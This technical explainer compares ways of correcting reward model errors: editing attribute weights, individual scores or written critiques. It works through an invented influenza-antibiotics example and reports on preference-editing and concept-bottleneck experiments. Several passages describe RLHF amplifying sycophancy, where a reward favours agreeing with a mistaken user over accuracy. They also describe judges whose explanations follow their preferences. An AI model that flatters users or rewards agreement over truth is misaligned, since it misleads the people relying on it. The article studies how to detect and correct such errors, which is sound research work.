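# Correcting reward model errors by editing attribute weights versus editing written critiques

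## What it means to correct a reward model's judgment

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers, or picks the better of two, as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers use one because training a language model takes far more judgments than people can make. They collect a limited number of comparisons from raters, who read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They fit the reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Practitioners call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers it at book length.

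A typical reward model turns an answer into a single number using many unnamed features, so a person who notices a mistake has no direct way to correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) argue in *From Weights to Words* that this opacity leaves people unable to inspect, contest or correct what the model has inferred. Some researchers therefore build the reward from named attributes, such as accuracy, whose weights a person can change. Others have the model write out its reasons in a critique, which a person can edit. The choice between these designs largely determines what a correction does and how much else it affects.

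### A reward made of attributes

An attribute is a named dimension on which a model scores an answer. The attribute score, s, records how much of the attribute one particular answer shows. The attribute weight, w, sets how much the attribute counts towards the reward, across all answers. The reward is the weighted sum over all attributes k:

r = Σₖ wₖ sₖ

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, use a reward of this form to train language models, with each attribute spelled out as a rubric item, that is, a criterion with a scoring scale. To get from two rewards to a prediction about which answer a rater will prefer, most of the field relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

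P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Developers who fit the weights to data pick the values that make the raters' recorded choices most probable under this formula.

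Take an invented example. A user with influenza writes that antibiotics will clear it up and asks how long to take them. Answer A explains that antibiotics do not act on viruses and suggests what to do instead. Answer B accepts the premise, lays out a course of treatment and wishes the user well. The reward model scores answers from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and agreement with the user, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 (weights need not add up to one). Answer A scores (8, 6, 3) and answer B scores (6, 6, 9), so that

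r(A) = 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.0
r(B) = 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4

The model wrongly scores B above A by 1.4, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the chance that a rater prefers A is σ(−1.4), or about 20%. Accuracy puts A ahead by 1.0, completeness contributes equally to both, and agreement puts B ahead by 2.4. This breakdown is exact only because the model's builders made the reward a sum of named parts. A similar breakdown is much less reliable in ordinary reward models. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) splits a reward linearly among a model's internal components, but on two production reward models those shares did not predict which components caused the score.

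A weight of 0.4 on agreement is plausible. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how raters who favour answers that affirm the user's stance can produce a learned reward that favours agreement over correctness. In the idealised case they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β set to 1, the gap of 1.4 in the example would make B about four times as likely, relative to A, as it was before training. An error that matters little in a single judgment can therefore become a habit when the reward is used to train a language model.

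### Changing a weight, changing a score

Someone who thinks agreement counts for too much can cut its weight from 0.4 to 0.1, and A then wins 6.1 to 5.7. Someone who reads answer B and notices that its central claim is false can instead lower B's accuracy score from 6 to 3 without changing the weights. A then wins only 7.0 to 6.9, and the formula gives it a 52% chance.

The two repairs affect other comparisons differently. Suppose a second user has a cold, plans to rest and drink plenty of water, and asks whether this is sensible. Answer C endorses the plan but makes a small error about how long colds last. Answer D gets its details right but casts doubt on a good plan. C scores (7, 6, 8), D scores (8, 6, 5), and C rightly wins under the original weights.

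| Pair | Original reward | Agreement weight cut to 0.1 | B's accuracy score cut to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B (A is better) | 7.0 to 8.4, wrong | 6.1 to 5.7, right | 7.0 to 6.9, right |
| C against D (C is better) | 8.5 to 7.8, right | 6.1 to 6.3, wrong | 8.5 to 7.8, right |

The loss of the second pair is a side effect, meaning a judgment that was right before the correction and is wrong after it. The pairs at risk are easy to predict, because changing a weight moves every pair's margin by the size of the change times the difference between the two answers' scores on that attribute. The cut of 0.3 gains A 1.8 points on B, enough to overcome a deficit of 1.4, but C loses 0.9 points against D, which is more than its lead of 0.7. Changing an answer's score on an attribute moves the margin by the change times the attribute's weight, and only in comparisons that involve that answer.

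A smaller cut to the agreement weight would not have helped. With the other weights held fixed, A beats B only if the agreement weight is below one sixth, and C beats D only if it is above that. No set of weights gets both pairs right. The score differences are (2, 0, −6) for A against B and (−1, 0, 3) for C against D. The second list is the first multiplied by minus one half, so any weights that favour A over B also favour D over C. If people are right to prefer both A and C, the error cannot lie in the weights alone.

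The error may lie in the score. Once B's accuracy is corrected to 3, every agreement weight between 0.17 and 0.42 ranks both pairs correctly. The original weight of 0.4 is just inside that range, which explains the near-tie. Lowering it to 0.3 would now give A a lead of 0.7 and C a lead of 0.4. So the weight may well also have been somewhat too high, but a person could see this only after correcting the score.

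The error may instead lie in the list of attributes. The example uses one score for agreement with the user, whether the user is right or wrong. Shapira and colleagues separate the two cases mathematically. They measure how far an answer endorses the user's stance, and count this as sycophancy only where the stance is false. If the reward model also separated them, starting with a weight of 0.4 on each kind of agreement, a person could cut the weight on agreement with false beliefs to 0.1. A would beat B by 6.1 to 5.7, as before, and C would still beat D by 8.5 to 7.8. But something has to score the new attribute, and it is often unclear whether the user's belief is false. Gaebler and colleagues avoid this problem by having the grader compare an answer with fresh answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and score whether the substance changes.

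Some attribute models have no fixed set of weights to edit. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use a small network to choose the weights for each request. They reason that safety should count heavily for a dangerous request but little for a mathematics problem. Most of their attribute scores also rose with the length of the answer, so any choice of positive weights would have preserved a preference for long answers. They therefore subtracted from each attribute score a multiple of the verbosity score, just large enough to remove its correlation with verbosity. The scorer in the invented example may have a similar weakness if it rated B's accuracy at 6 partly because B sounded obliging.

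### The same repair through a critique

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique, a comment on the answers' faults or on why one beats the other, and then gives a verdict. It can still supply a number for training. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual device, which takes as the reward the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "A" or "B" as its verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, write the process as a product of two steps:

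P(critique, verdict | request, A, B) = P(critique | request, A, B) × P(verdict | request, A, B, critique)

For the influenza question, suppose the critique is that both answers are accurate and equally complete, but B is better because it is more encouraging and works with the user's own plan. The person correcting it replaces the claim that B is accurate with a statement that B recommends antibiotics for a viral infection, on which they have no effect. The judge then gives a new verdict from the edited text and picks A. In terms of the formula, the person has done the first step by hand and the judge has repeated only the second.

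Editing the critique affects only this comparison, because the edited text isn't used anywhere else. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same. When the model compares C and D, it writes a new critique from those parameters, so C still wins. If another user asks about antibiotics for influenza and the model compares two new answers, it may well repeat its false claim.

A correction is local if it changes only the judgment of the answer or pair that a person corrected, and global if it also changes judgments of cases that nobody looked at. Editing a critique is the most local of the three repairs, since it affects one comparison. Editing B's accuracy score affects every comparison that includes B, which matters when a developer ranks many answers to the same request. Editing a weight is global from the start. A critique edit becomes global only if somebody stores it,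 for instance among the instructions that the judge reads with later cases, or trains the model on it, as Wang, Wang and colleagues do with human-written critiques. It can then have side effects too. For example, a stored note that B was wrong to go along with the user could count against C, which was right to do so.

Once a person changes a number in the weighted sum, the result follows by arithmetic. Editing a critique doesn't determine the result in the same way, because in the second step a generative model takes the request and both answers as input along with the critique, and can still pick B regardless of the edit.

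Evidence on how closely judges follow edited text is mixed, and it comes from experiments that edited the written criterion for judging, which is not quite the same as a critique. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations, kept the answers unchanged and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed in 16.8% of cases with answers from the language model Gemma and 32.2% with answers from LLaMA. Some of these failures may be due to faulty criteria, because Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote the reversed versions and their quality was only spot-checked by hand. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) found a strong response to edits. Changing a single criterion on 398 pairs moved the judge's preference towards the answer the change was meant to favour by an average of 4.58 in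 log-odds, enough to turn even odds into about 99 to 1. Judges can therefore respond strongly to edited text, but a person who edits it needs to check the new verdict before assuming that the correction has worked.

One reason an edited critique may not change the verdict is that a judge's explanation may follow its preference instead of producing it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges the same pairs of summaries with different labels attached, some true, some inverted and some meaningless, and found that both explanations and rankings shifted towards the labels. Their remedy combines features of both kinds of reward model. The judge first writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the source. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each criterion from them alone before a weighted sum determines the ranking. A person's edit to such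 a note would be more clearly connected to the verdict than an edit to a free-form critique. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) deliberately limits the influence of corrections. Its critic, another language model, sees a proposed correction along with an instruction not to defer to it, and has to check the reasoning for itself. This protects against bad corrections but means the critic sometimes ignores good ones.

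### Which edit reaches which error

The faults in the example, and some near relatives of them, sort as follows.

| Error | What it would look like in the example | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | B gets 6 for accuracy although its central claim is false | Changing that score; a weight edit can only mask the error |
| Wrong weight | Agreement outweighs accuracy more than people want, over many pairs | Changing the weight; score edits would have to falsify correct scores |
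| Missing attribute | Agreement with a mistaken user and with a correct one share a score | Adding an attribute, then scoring and weighting it |
| False claim | The critique describes B as accurate | Deleting or rebutting the claim |
| Omission | The critique never mentions that influenza is viral | Adding the point |
| Misjudged importance | The critique notes B's error but ranks warmth above it | Rewriting the comparison of the two points |
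| Verdict that does not follow | The critique favours A and the verdict is B | Overriding the verdict or changing the judge; the critique needs no edit |

A false claim in a critique corresponds roughly to a wrong attribute score, an omission to a missing attribute, and misjudged importance to a wrong weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues likewise treat a critique as a written statement of which attributes matter in a given case and how much. But an omission is easier to fix in a critique, where it takes one sentence, than in a list of attributes, where the new attribute must be defined, scored on every answer and given a weight. Leaving the attribute out is also risky. Gaebler and colleagues warn that if a rubric omits a behaviour, changing the weight of something it includes may shift the omitted behaviour in uncontrolled ways. A critique can also reach a verdict that does not follow from its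 claims. This error has no counterpart among the attributes, because a correctly calculated weighted sum always follows from its scores and weights.

False claims and omissions are both common in practice. The training method in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by marking each point that a critique should make as matched, missing or incorrect. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a real case much like the invented one, in which a judge compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, declared both factually correct and preferred the better-organised one. The verdict was right, but the human critique pointed out historical inaccuracies in the other account. They found that flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% of those from a smaller model trained specially as a judge.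 These models date from 2025, and "flawed" here means that the critique did not sufficiently match a human one, so the count may include critiques that made valid points the human did not raise. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Someone who already knows that a verdict is wrong can therefore expect to find something to fix in the critique, but finding a mistake there reveals fairly little about whether the verdict is wrong.

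### Four questions to put to any correction

A developer can spot a suspicious weight on a list without reading any answers. To doubt B's accuracy score of 6, someone has to read B and know something about antibiotics, because the number alone gives no sign of an error. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) criticizes attribute models in general because their individual scores are themselves opaque. A critique puts the false claim into words, though a reader who doesn't know the subject may believe it.

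It is easy to underestimate the effort a correction takes. Changing a weight means typing one number, but choosing that number is hard. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) notes that people find it much harder to state how much each feature should count than to rank the features, and in its tests even people's rankings predicted their later choices poorly. Whoever changes the weight must also check for side effects. Editing a critique requires no such check, but it takes reading and writing that must be repeated for each case.

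The two kinds of correction also differ in how far they spread. A weight edit can fix or break judgments on unseen pairs, whereas a critique edit can't affect them. For most purposes, a weight edit that fixed a thousand unseen pairs and broke ten would be worthwhile.

Finally, a correction should raise the model's accuracy. A flipped verdict on the pair that prompted the correction is weak evidence that accuracy has risen, because the person chose the edit in order to flip it. A better test is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on choices not used to fit the model. Of the two invented pairs, the model got one right before the weight edit and one after it, but got both right after the score edit. With critiques, a verdict can also be right for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring separately how well a judge's reasoning matches people's reasoning,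 and reports that training for this match as well as for correct verdicts raised the match from 25% to 37%.

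## Editing the preferences a model has inferred from choices

People find it hard to say how much weight an attribute deserves, but most can say whether they like funny films. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this easier kind of question in a method that infers a person's preferences from a series of choices, states each inference in a sentence, and lets the person accept or change it. In two experiments, they tested whether these edits helped the model predict held-out choices.

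The model has the same form as the reward in the influenza example, except that each person has their own weights. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2025) describes a method that also learned separate weights for each annotator, in this case on subjective features of AI answers, which improved its predictions of their preferences.

### From reasons to attributes

A language model, Qwen3-32B, generates the attributes. It receives 100 pairs of options, such as two films, and lists five reasons why someone might choose each option. A typical reason is a taste for satirical, irreverent humour. The model merges these thousand reasons into about fifty themes, then condenses the themes into named attributes, each with a description of its low and high ends. The films experiment used ten attributes, including humour, emotional depth and suspense. The dilemmas experiment used ten others, including moral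 integrity, privacy and adherence to tradition.

The next step is to score options on each attribute. A second model converts the text of every option into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The language model compares pairs of options on one attribute at a time, such as which of two films is funnier. It compares each pair in both orders, and the program discards inconsistent answers. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the remaining wins and losses into a humour score for each film. A regression then finds the direction in embedding space along which those scores rise, expressed as a list of 4,096 coefficients. Multiplying each number in a film's embedding by its coefficient and adding up the results gives the film's humour score.

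Participants could edit only the weights, so if the humour direction gave a dry comedy too low a score, they could not correct it.

### From a choice to a sentence

After each choice, the program calculates how much more of each attribute the chosen option had than the rejected one. It picks the three attributes with the largest differences, after adjusting for each attribute's scale, and sorts each difference into one of five levels. For films, the levels are "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". For dilemmas, they run from "downplay" to "prioritize". Someone who picks a comedy over a war film might read that they love humour and aren't into action.

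These sentences describe the choice just made, not the weights the model has built up so far. A person who picks a violent film because of its director will still read that they like action. An edit can correct this kind of mistake, in which the model attributes a choice to the wrong attribute of the film.

The experiments tested two kinds of edit. One lets the person affirm or remove an inference, and the other lets them move it to any of the five levels. For the viewer who dislikes violence but loves the director, removing the inference counts as zero, which cancels the supposed liking for action but doesn't record the dislike. On the five-level scale, the viewer can record it by choosing "prefer to skip".

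### How an edit changes a weight

Each level has a numerical value, and the middle level is zero. For each attribute, the program averages the values from all the choices in which that attribute appeared, counting removed inferences as zero. It then multiplies these averages by a constant so that their overall size matches that of the weights fitted to the choices alone. The edits therefore affect the pattern of likes and dislikes but not their overall strength, which is set by the choices.

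Write w for the list of weights, w̄ for the list that comes from the edits, and dₜ for the chosen option's attribute scores minus the rejected option's scores in choice t. Apart from constant factors, the program finds the weights that minimise

−Σₜ log σ(w · dₜ) + λ‖w‖² + μ‖w − w̄‖²

The first term comes from the choice likelihood and grows when the weights make the person's actual choices improbable. The second is a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small. Without it, ten weights fitted to 20 choices could easily follow chance patterns. The third is a prior centred on the edits. It penalises movement away from w̄, and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

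Suppose four of a person's choices were between films that differed only by one unit of humour, and the person picked the funnier film in three of them. Fitted to these choices alone, the weight on humour is 1.10, which gives a 75% chance that the person will pick the funnier film next time. But the person has repeatedly moved the inferred preference for humour down the scale, and after rescaling, these edits put the weight at −0.5. With μ at 0.5 and no ridge penalty, the best weight is 0.25 and the chance drops to 56%. The edits have moved the weight just over halfway from 1.10 to −0.5, but the funnier film is still the more likely choice.

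Editing an inferred preference gives a person less control than a developer has over a rubric, where a new weight applies exactly as entered. This weaker control makes sense when both sources of evidence may be wrong, since the person may have misdescribed their taste and the model may have misinterpreted their choices.

### The two experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. In one experiment, 450 people read pairs of actions and chose the more ethical or understandable one. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Everyone made 20 choices after five practice rounds. About a third of each group only made choices. After each choice, another third could affirm or remove three inferences, and the remaining third could move the three inferences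 on the five-level scale.

In an editing condition, adjusting ten weights for one person meant reviewing 60 inferences. The median session lasted 14 minutes and 11 seconds on dilemmas and 9 minutes and 54 seconds on films, and participants were paid $3.75. These medians pool all three conditions, so they don't show how much time editing added. Dividing them by 60 gives about 14 seconds per inference on dilemmas and 10 on films. Because that includes the practice rounds, the choices themselves and some final questions, a typical edit probably took only a few seconds.

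The program measured held-out accuracy by fitting the weights to 19 of a person's 20 choices, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for each choice. In the choice-only condition, ten named attributes predicted choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Both gains are larger than any from editing.

The table compares the editing conditions with a model that had the same attributes and choices but no prior. It gives the change in accuracy at two sets of settings. For the tuned settings, the researchers chose μ, λ and the values of the five levels using four fifths of the participants and measured the gain on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had covered everyone. The program used the live settings during the sessions, with a stronger prior on both dilemmas (μ = 2) and films (μ = 1). The researchers had picked these to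 give cautious previews and had not optimised them for accuracy. The last two columns show how participants compared the edited and unedited models, on six-point scales where positive numbers favour the edited one.

| Domain and type of edit | Accuracy change, tuned settings | Accuracy change, live settings | Preference for edited profile | Rating of edited model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
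| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 | +0.52 |

With 20 choices per person, a gain of 4.5 points means about one more correct prediction per participant, and a gain of 2.3 points means about one more for every two participants. These gains are modest, but the participants had no training beyond five practice rounds. Neither type of edit is clearly better, because affirming and removing gave the larger gain on dilemmas but none on films, and the statistical tests compared each condition only with its own unedited model.

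Some of the 4.5-point gain may come from a worse baseline. In a separate search over the whole sample, with λ fixed at 0.01, the best gain for the same condition was only 2.5 points, even though picking the best setting on the same people should inflate the result. The tuned analysis also varied λ, and the selected value was nearly always 0.001. This weaker ridge penalty leaves the unedited model more prone to overfitting.

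It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from participants' knowledge. A participant who affirms every inference without reading it still changes the model, because the prior then pulls the weights towards the average differences between chosen and rejected options. This may improve the model by itself when there are few choices to fit. The unedited model has no prior, so comparing it with the edited model doesn't separate this effect from the value of the edits. A control condition in which the program affirmed every inference automatically would separate them.

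Simulations suggest that real edits are less informative than ideal ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues created artificial participants with known weights who edited truthfully, except for a 10% chance of error on each attribute. On dilemmas, with the same settings as the live experiment, these participants' edits raised accuracy by 3.7 points with affirming and removing and by 5.7 points with the five levels. Real participants' edits raised it by 1.8 and 1.1 points, respectively. Unlike the artificial participants, the real ones apparently did not benefit from the finer scale. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that people consistently overstate or understate some of their preferences.

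### Why edits help most at the start

A choice shows which option a person preferred but not why. Two films usually differ on several attributes, so after one or two choices many sets of weights explain the person's behaviour equally well. An edit can rule some of them out immediately. A viewer who removes an inference about action gives the model information it could otherwise get only from more choices between films with different amounts of action.

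As choices accumulate, they begin to provide this information themselves. They also outweigh the prior, because each new choice adds to the first term of the objective while the third term stays at the same strength. In the invented example, the edits lowered the humour weight by 0.85 when there were four choices. If the person had picked the funnier film in 30 of 40 pairs, the same edits would have lowered it by only 0.18, to 0.92. More edits would not offset this, because the program averages them and leaves μ unchanged.

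In the experiments, too, the edited model performed much better than the unedited one when the researchers refitted them using only a few choices. The two converged as the number of choices grew from 1 to 19.

This limits the method's usefulness for an ordinary reward model. Edits help most when the model knows little about a new user, but developers usually want to correct a model that has already learned from many thousands of comparisons. With that much data, a prior of the same strength would hardly move the weights. A developer could raise μ, but would then have to decide how far to trust the editor over the recorded choices. That decision matters because, at the live settings, a stronger prior removed much of the benefit on dilemmas and nearly all of it on films.

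### Preferring a profile that predicts no better

After making their choices, participants in the editing conditions saw two profiles of their own preferences side by side in random order, one from the edited model and one from the unedited model, and said which was more accurate. They also rated one prediction from each model, using pairs of options on which the models disagreed when possible. Participants favored the edited model on both measures in all four cases, including affirming and removing preferences about films, where edits did not improve accuracy.

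Participants' judgments differed from the measured gains in accuracy in more than that one case. The right comparison is accuracy at the live settings, because the program used those settings to produce the profiles and predictions that participants judged. At those settings, participants endorsed the edited model in three conditions where its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Their preference for the edited profile was also about twice as strong on films as on dilemmas, although the gains in accuracy were smaller on films.

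Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words. That could explain why the profiles felt right, but a profile may also feel right because it repeats what the person has just told the program. Someone who has confirmed an interest in suspense several times will recognise it in a summary, whether or not it affects what they watch. The ratings of predictions have a related weakness, because participants saw the model's predicted choice before judging it and may have persuaded themselves to agree with it.

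People can accept false accounts of their own preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and sometimes then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. The participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. In earlier experiments on moral attitudes, cited by Wu, people caught between a third and a half of such swaps. Taste in films is probably more settled than an opinion about an unfamiliar piece of text, so people may be harder to fool about it. Still, if someone clicks to affirm a sentence that a program has written about their preferences, the click is weak evidence that the sentence is true.

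Research on recommender systems gives another reason for doubt. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes solid evidence that giving users control makes them more satisfied even when it reduces accuracy. The clearest case is a 2018 experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, described in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), in which users reported higher satisfaction with a system even though its controls had random effects. A rise in satisfaction therefore can't by itself show that a correction has worked.

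Satisfaction can still matter for other reasons. In the forecasting experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. They performed better as a result, because the algorithm was usually better than their own judgment. People's edits can also contain information that their ratings don't. GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* reports that when users of the film site MovieLens adjusted their own recommendations, they said the new lists fitted their preferences better. Most of them had moved the lists towards more popular films. This shared direction is better evidence of a fault in the original recommendations than the favourable ratings are, because people who merely enjoyed having a control would have no reason to move it the same way.

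There are also errors that only the user can identify. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that infers a profile from a researcher's papers, one sentence at a time, and lets the researcher edit or disable each sentence. In interviews, 21 users found 73% of its profiles, suggested actions and reports satisfactory. They also pointed out profile sentences that overstated their expertise, or that applied to some of their papers but not to them in general. Language models acting as judges could not predict the users' satisfaction any better than always guessing the most common rating. A developer therefore has good reason to ask users about a correction, but also needs to test it on choices the users made without seeing the model's prediction, because asking alone would have made affirming and removing preferences look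 successful on films.

### How far this carries over to reward models

Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 attributes for answers written by language models, but did not test them with participants. These attributes came from only 50 answers and accounted for about 6% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with about 15% for the ten attributes in each of the other two domains.

The attributes may still predict choices well despite the low figure, because variance measures how much the answers differ, and people may not care about most of those differences. On films, the ten named attributes predicted choices about as well as the ten directions that capture the most variance. *What's in My Human Feedback?* gives another reason for optimism, as it reports that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the predictive power of opaque models across seven datasets. But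 it found its features in a different way, so the result may not hold for these 15 attributes.

A more practical problem is that the 15 attributes overlap. On a scale where 1 means an attribute is uncorrelated with the others, they averaged 0.54, while the averages were 0.88 for dilemmas and 0.84 for films. For example, the list includes both practicality and actionability. A person who thinks the model overvalues practical advice could lower the weight on practicality and see little change, because the weight on actionability still favors much the same answers.

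The list also has no attribute for accuracy, though it includes conciseness, clarity, depth, formality and creativity. This follows from the language model's instructions for generating reasons, which call for tastes and exclude judgments of quality such as "It has better acting". Excluding quality makes sense for films, where the aim is to learn how people differ, but it leaves a reward model without the attribute that matters most in the influenza example.

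The difference between taste and fact also affects who is entitled to make the correction. A rater who says that antibiotics cure influenza is mistaken, however consistently they say it. But someone who says that they dislike action films is the best available authority on that, even if an imperfect one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators' answers do not express a settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

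Held-out accuracy, as these experiments measured it, would not reveal such a mistake, because it compares the model's predictions with the same person's other choices. A rater who believes antibiotics treat influenza will tend to keep choosing answers like B. If that rater raised the weight on agreement with the user, the model could predict the rater's choices better while becoming worse at judging medical answers.

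## Correcting single attribute scores, and noticing which one is wrong

Participants in the film experiment could change the weight given to humour, but not a film's humour score. In the influenza example, changing a score was the better correction, because answer B scored 6 for accuracy and should have scored 3. Most experiments on this kind of correction come from image recognition, where researchers call an attribute a "concept" and measure what happens when they replace the model's value with the correct one. Correcting a value can help a lot, but it depends on somebody making the correction.

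### Predicting through named attributes

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a predictor into two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x into a list of attribute scores, ŝ. The second part, f, turns those scores into a prediction, ŷ:

ŝ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ŝ)

The scores form a bottleneck because f receives nothing else about the input. A person can overwrite one score and run f again to see the new prediction. The reward in the influenza example works this way, with a weighted sum as f. Koh and colleagues warn that a direct path from the input to the prediction would make such edits unreliable, because the model could still be using the attribute through that path. A judge that reads an edited critique alongside both answers has a direct path of this kind.

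They tested the design on two tasks. In one, the model graded osteoarthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten attributes such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. In the other, it identified 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. Predicting through attributes did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On the birds, it raised the error rate from 17.5% for an ordinary network to between 19.9% and 24.3%, depending on how the researchers trained the two parts.

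In the correction experiments, a program replaced the model's score for an attribute with the stored label, and no annotator took part. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten attributes cut the root-mean-square error, roughly the size of a typical miss, from just over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but this took corrections to several groups of attributes, where one group might cover every possible wing colour. The order of correction may explain some of this difference. For x-rays, the researchers used separate images to measure which corrections helped most, and began with those. For birds, they chose groups at random, so many corrections probably had no bearing on the photograph.

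The program replaced a score with its true value whether or not the score was wrong, so "two corrections" may include scores that were already right. A radiologist working this way would only have to give the true value when asked, without having to notice which scores looked wrong.

The stored labels may also be better than a real person's answers. Crowd workers had disagreed about the birds, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. They call the bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike. The x-ray labels are more realistic, since most came from a single radiologist. Simulated corrections remain common. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also overwrites predicted scores with stored labels.

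### When a right score makes the prediction worse

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a best-case example of correcting a single score. A model labelled a photograph "barbershop" largely because it had wrongly detected a sign with that word on it. Setting the sign's score to zero fixed the label.

Larger tests in the same work showed that even true information about attributes can have side effects. On bird photographs, adjusting the scores using stored labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. The adjustment fixed 61% of the wrong predictions but made 10% of the right ones wrong. Since the model had been right about three times as often as it was wrong, this comes to roughly 830 corrections and 440 new mistakes. The balance was better on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, where the adjustment fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and made under 3% of the right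 ones wrong.

One cause is that f may have learned to compensate for the errors of g. For example, an accuracy scorer might be too cautious, giving 7 to answers that deserve 8 and 4 to answers that deserve 2. People value each true point of accuracy at 0.5, but the scorer halves every difference, so fitting the weight to people's choices gives 1.0. If one answer deserves 8 and another deserves 2 but leads by 4 points on everything else, the reported scores give the first an advantage of 3 on accuracy, and the second rightly wins by 1. Correcting the second answer's score from 4 to 2 raises the first answer's advantage to 5, so the first answer wrongly wins.

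Koh and colleagues saw this trade-off. Compared with training f on predicted attribute values, training it on true values made the model slightly less accurate before any correction but more accurate once all ten values had been replaced with true ones. In another version, they put so little emphasis on getting the attributes right that replacing the scores with true values slightly increased the error. A developer who expects people to correct scores should therefore fit the weights to scores that people have supplied or checked.

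On x-rays, corrections helped less when f was linear than when it was a small neural network, although both versions were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. The result matters for rewards because most of them are weighted sums, which are linear, so a gain measured on a more flexible model may not carry over to them. It is no reason to give up weighted sums, however, because the bird model also had a linear f and still gained a good deal from corrections.

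### Making each correction go further

In the basic design, correcting one score leaves the others unchanged. But attributes tend to occur together, so knowing that a bird has a red wing helps in guessing what its back looks like. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a model that updates the uncorrected scores after each correction, based on which attributes occur together in the training data, and f then uses the whole revised list.

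Accuracy on both the attributes and the final classification rose more per correction with this step than without it. In some cases, reaching a given level of performance took over 70% fewer corrections. The corrections again came from stored labels.

In the influenza example, lowering B's accuracy from 6 to 3 left A ahead by only 0.1. If inaccurate answers in the training data also tended to be incomplete, realignment might lower B's completeness from 6 to 5 and widen A's lead to 0.4. But if B's original completeness score was right, realignment has added an error. It would add even more error if the person's correction was itself mistaken. A simulation with true labels can't show how often people would make such mistakes.

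*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of inputs that the model got wrong and the corrections people made. When a new input resembles one of these, the program can either flag it as a likely mistake or reuse the old correction. Reusing a correction to answer B might help with the next answer that recommends antibiotics for influenza, but it might also wrongly mark down a similar-looking answer that recommends them for bacterial pneumonia. Flagging is safer because a person then decides. It also helps people find where to look for mistakes, a problem that simulated corrections leave out.

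### Choosing which reward scores to ask about

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built on this design. The model scores each answer on ten attributes, including correctness, truthfulness, safety, verbosity and readability, and adds the scores up with weights that depend on the request. For each score, it gives a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty.

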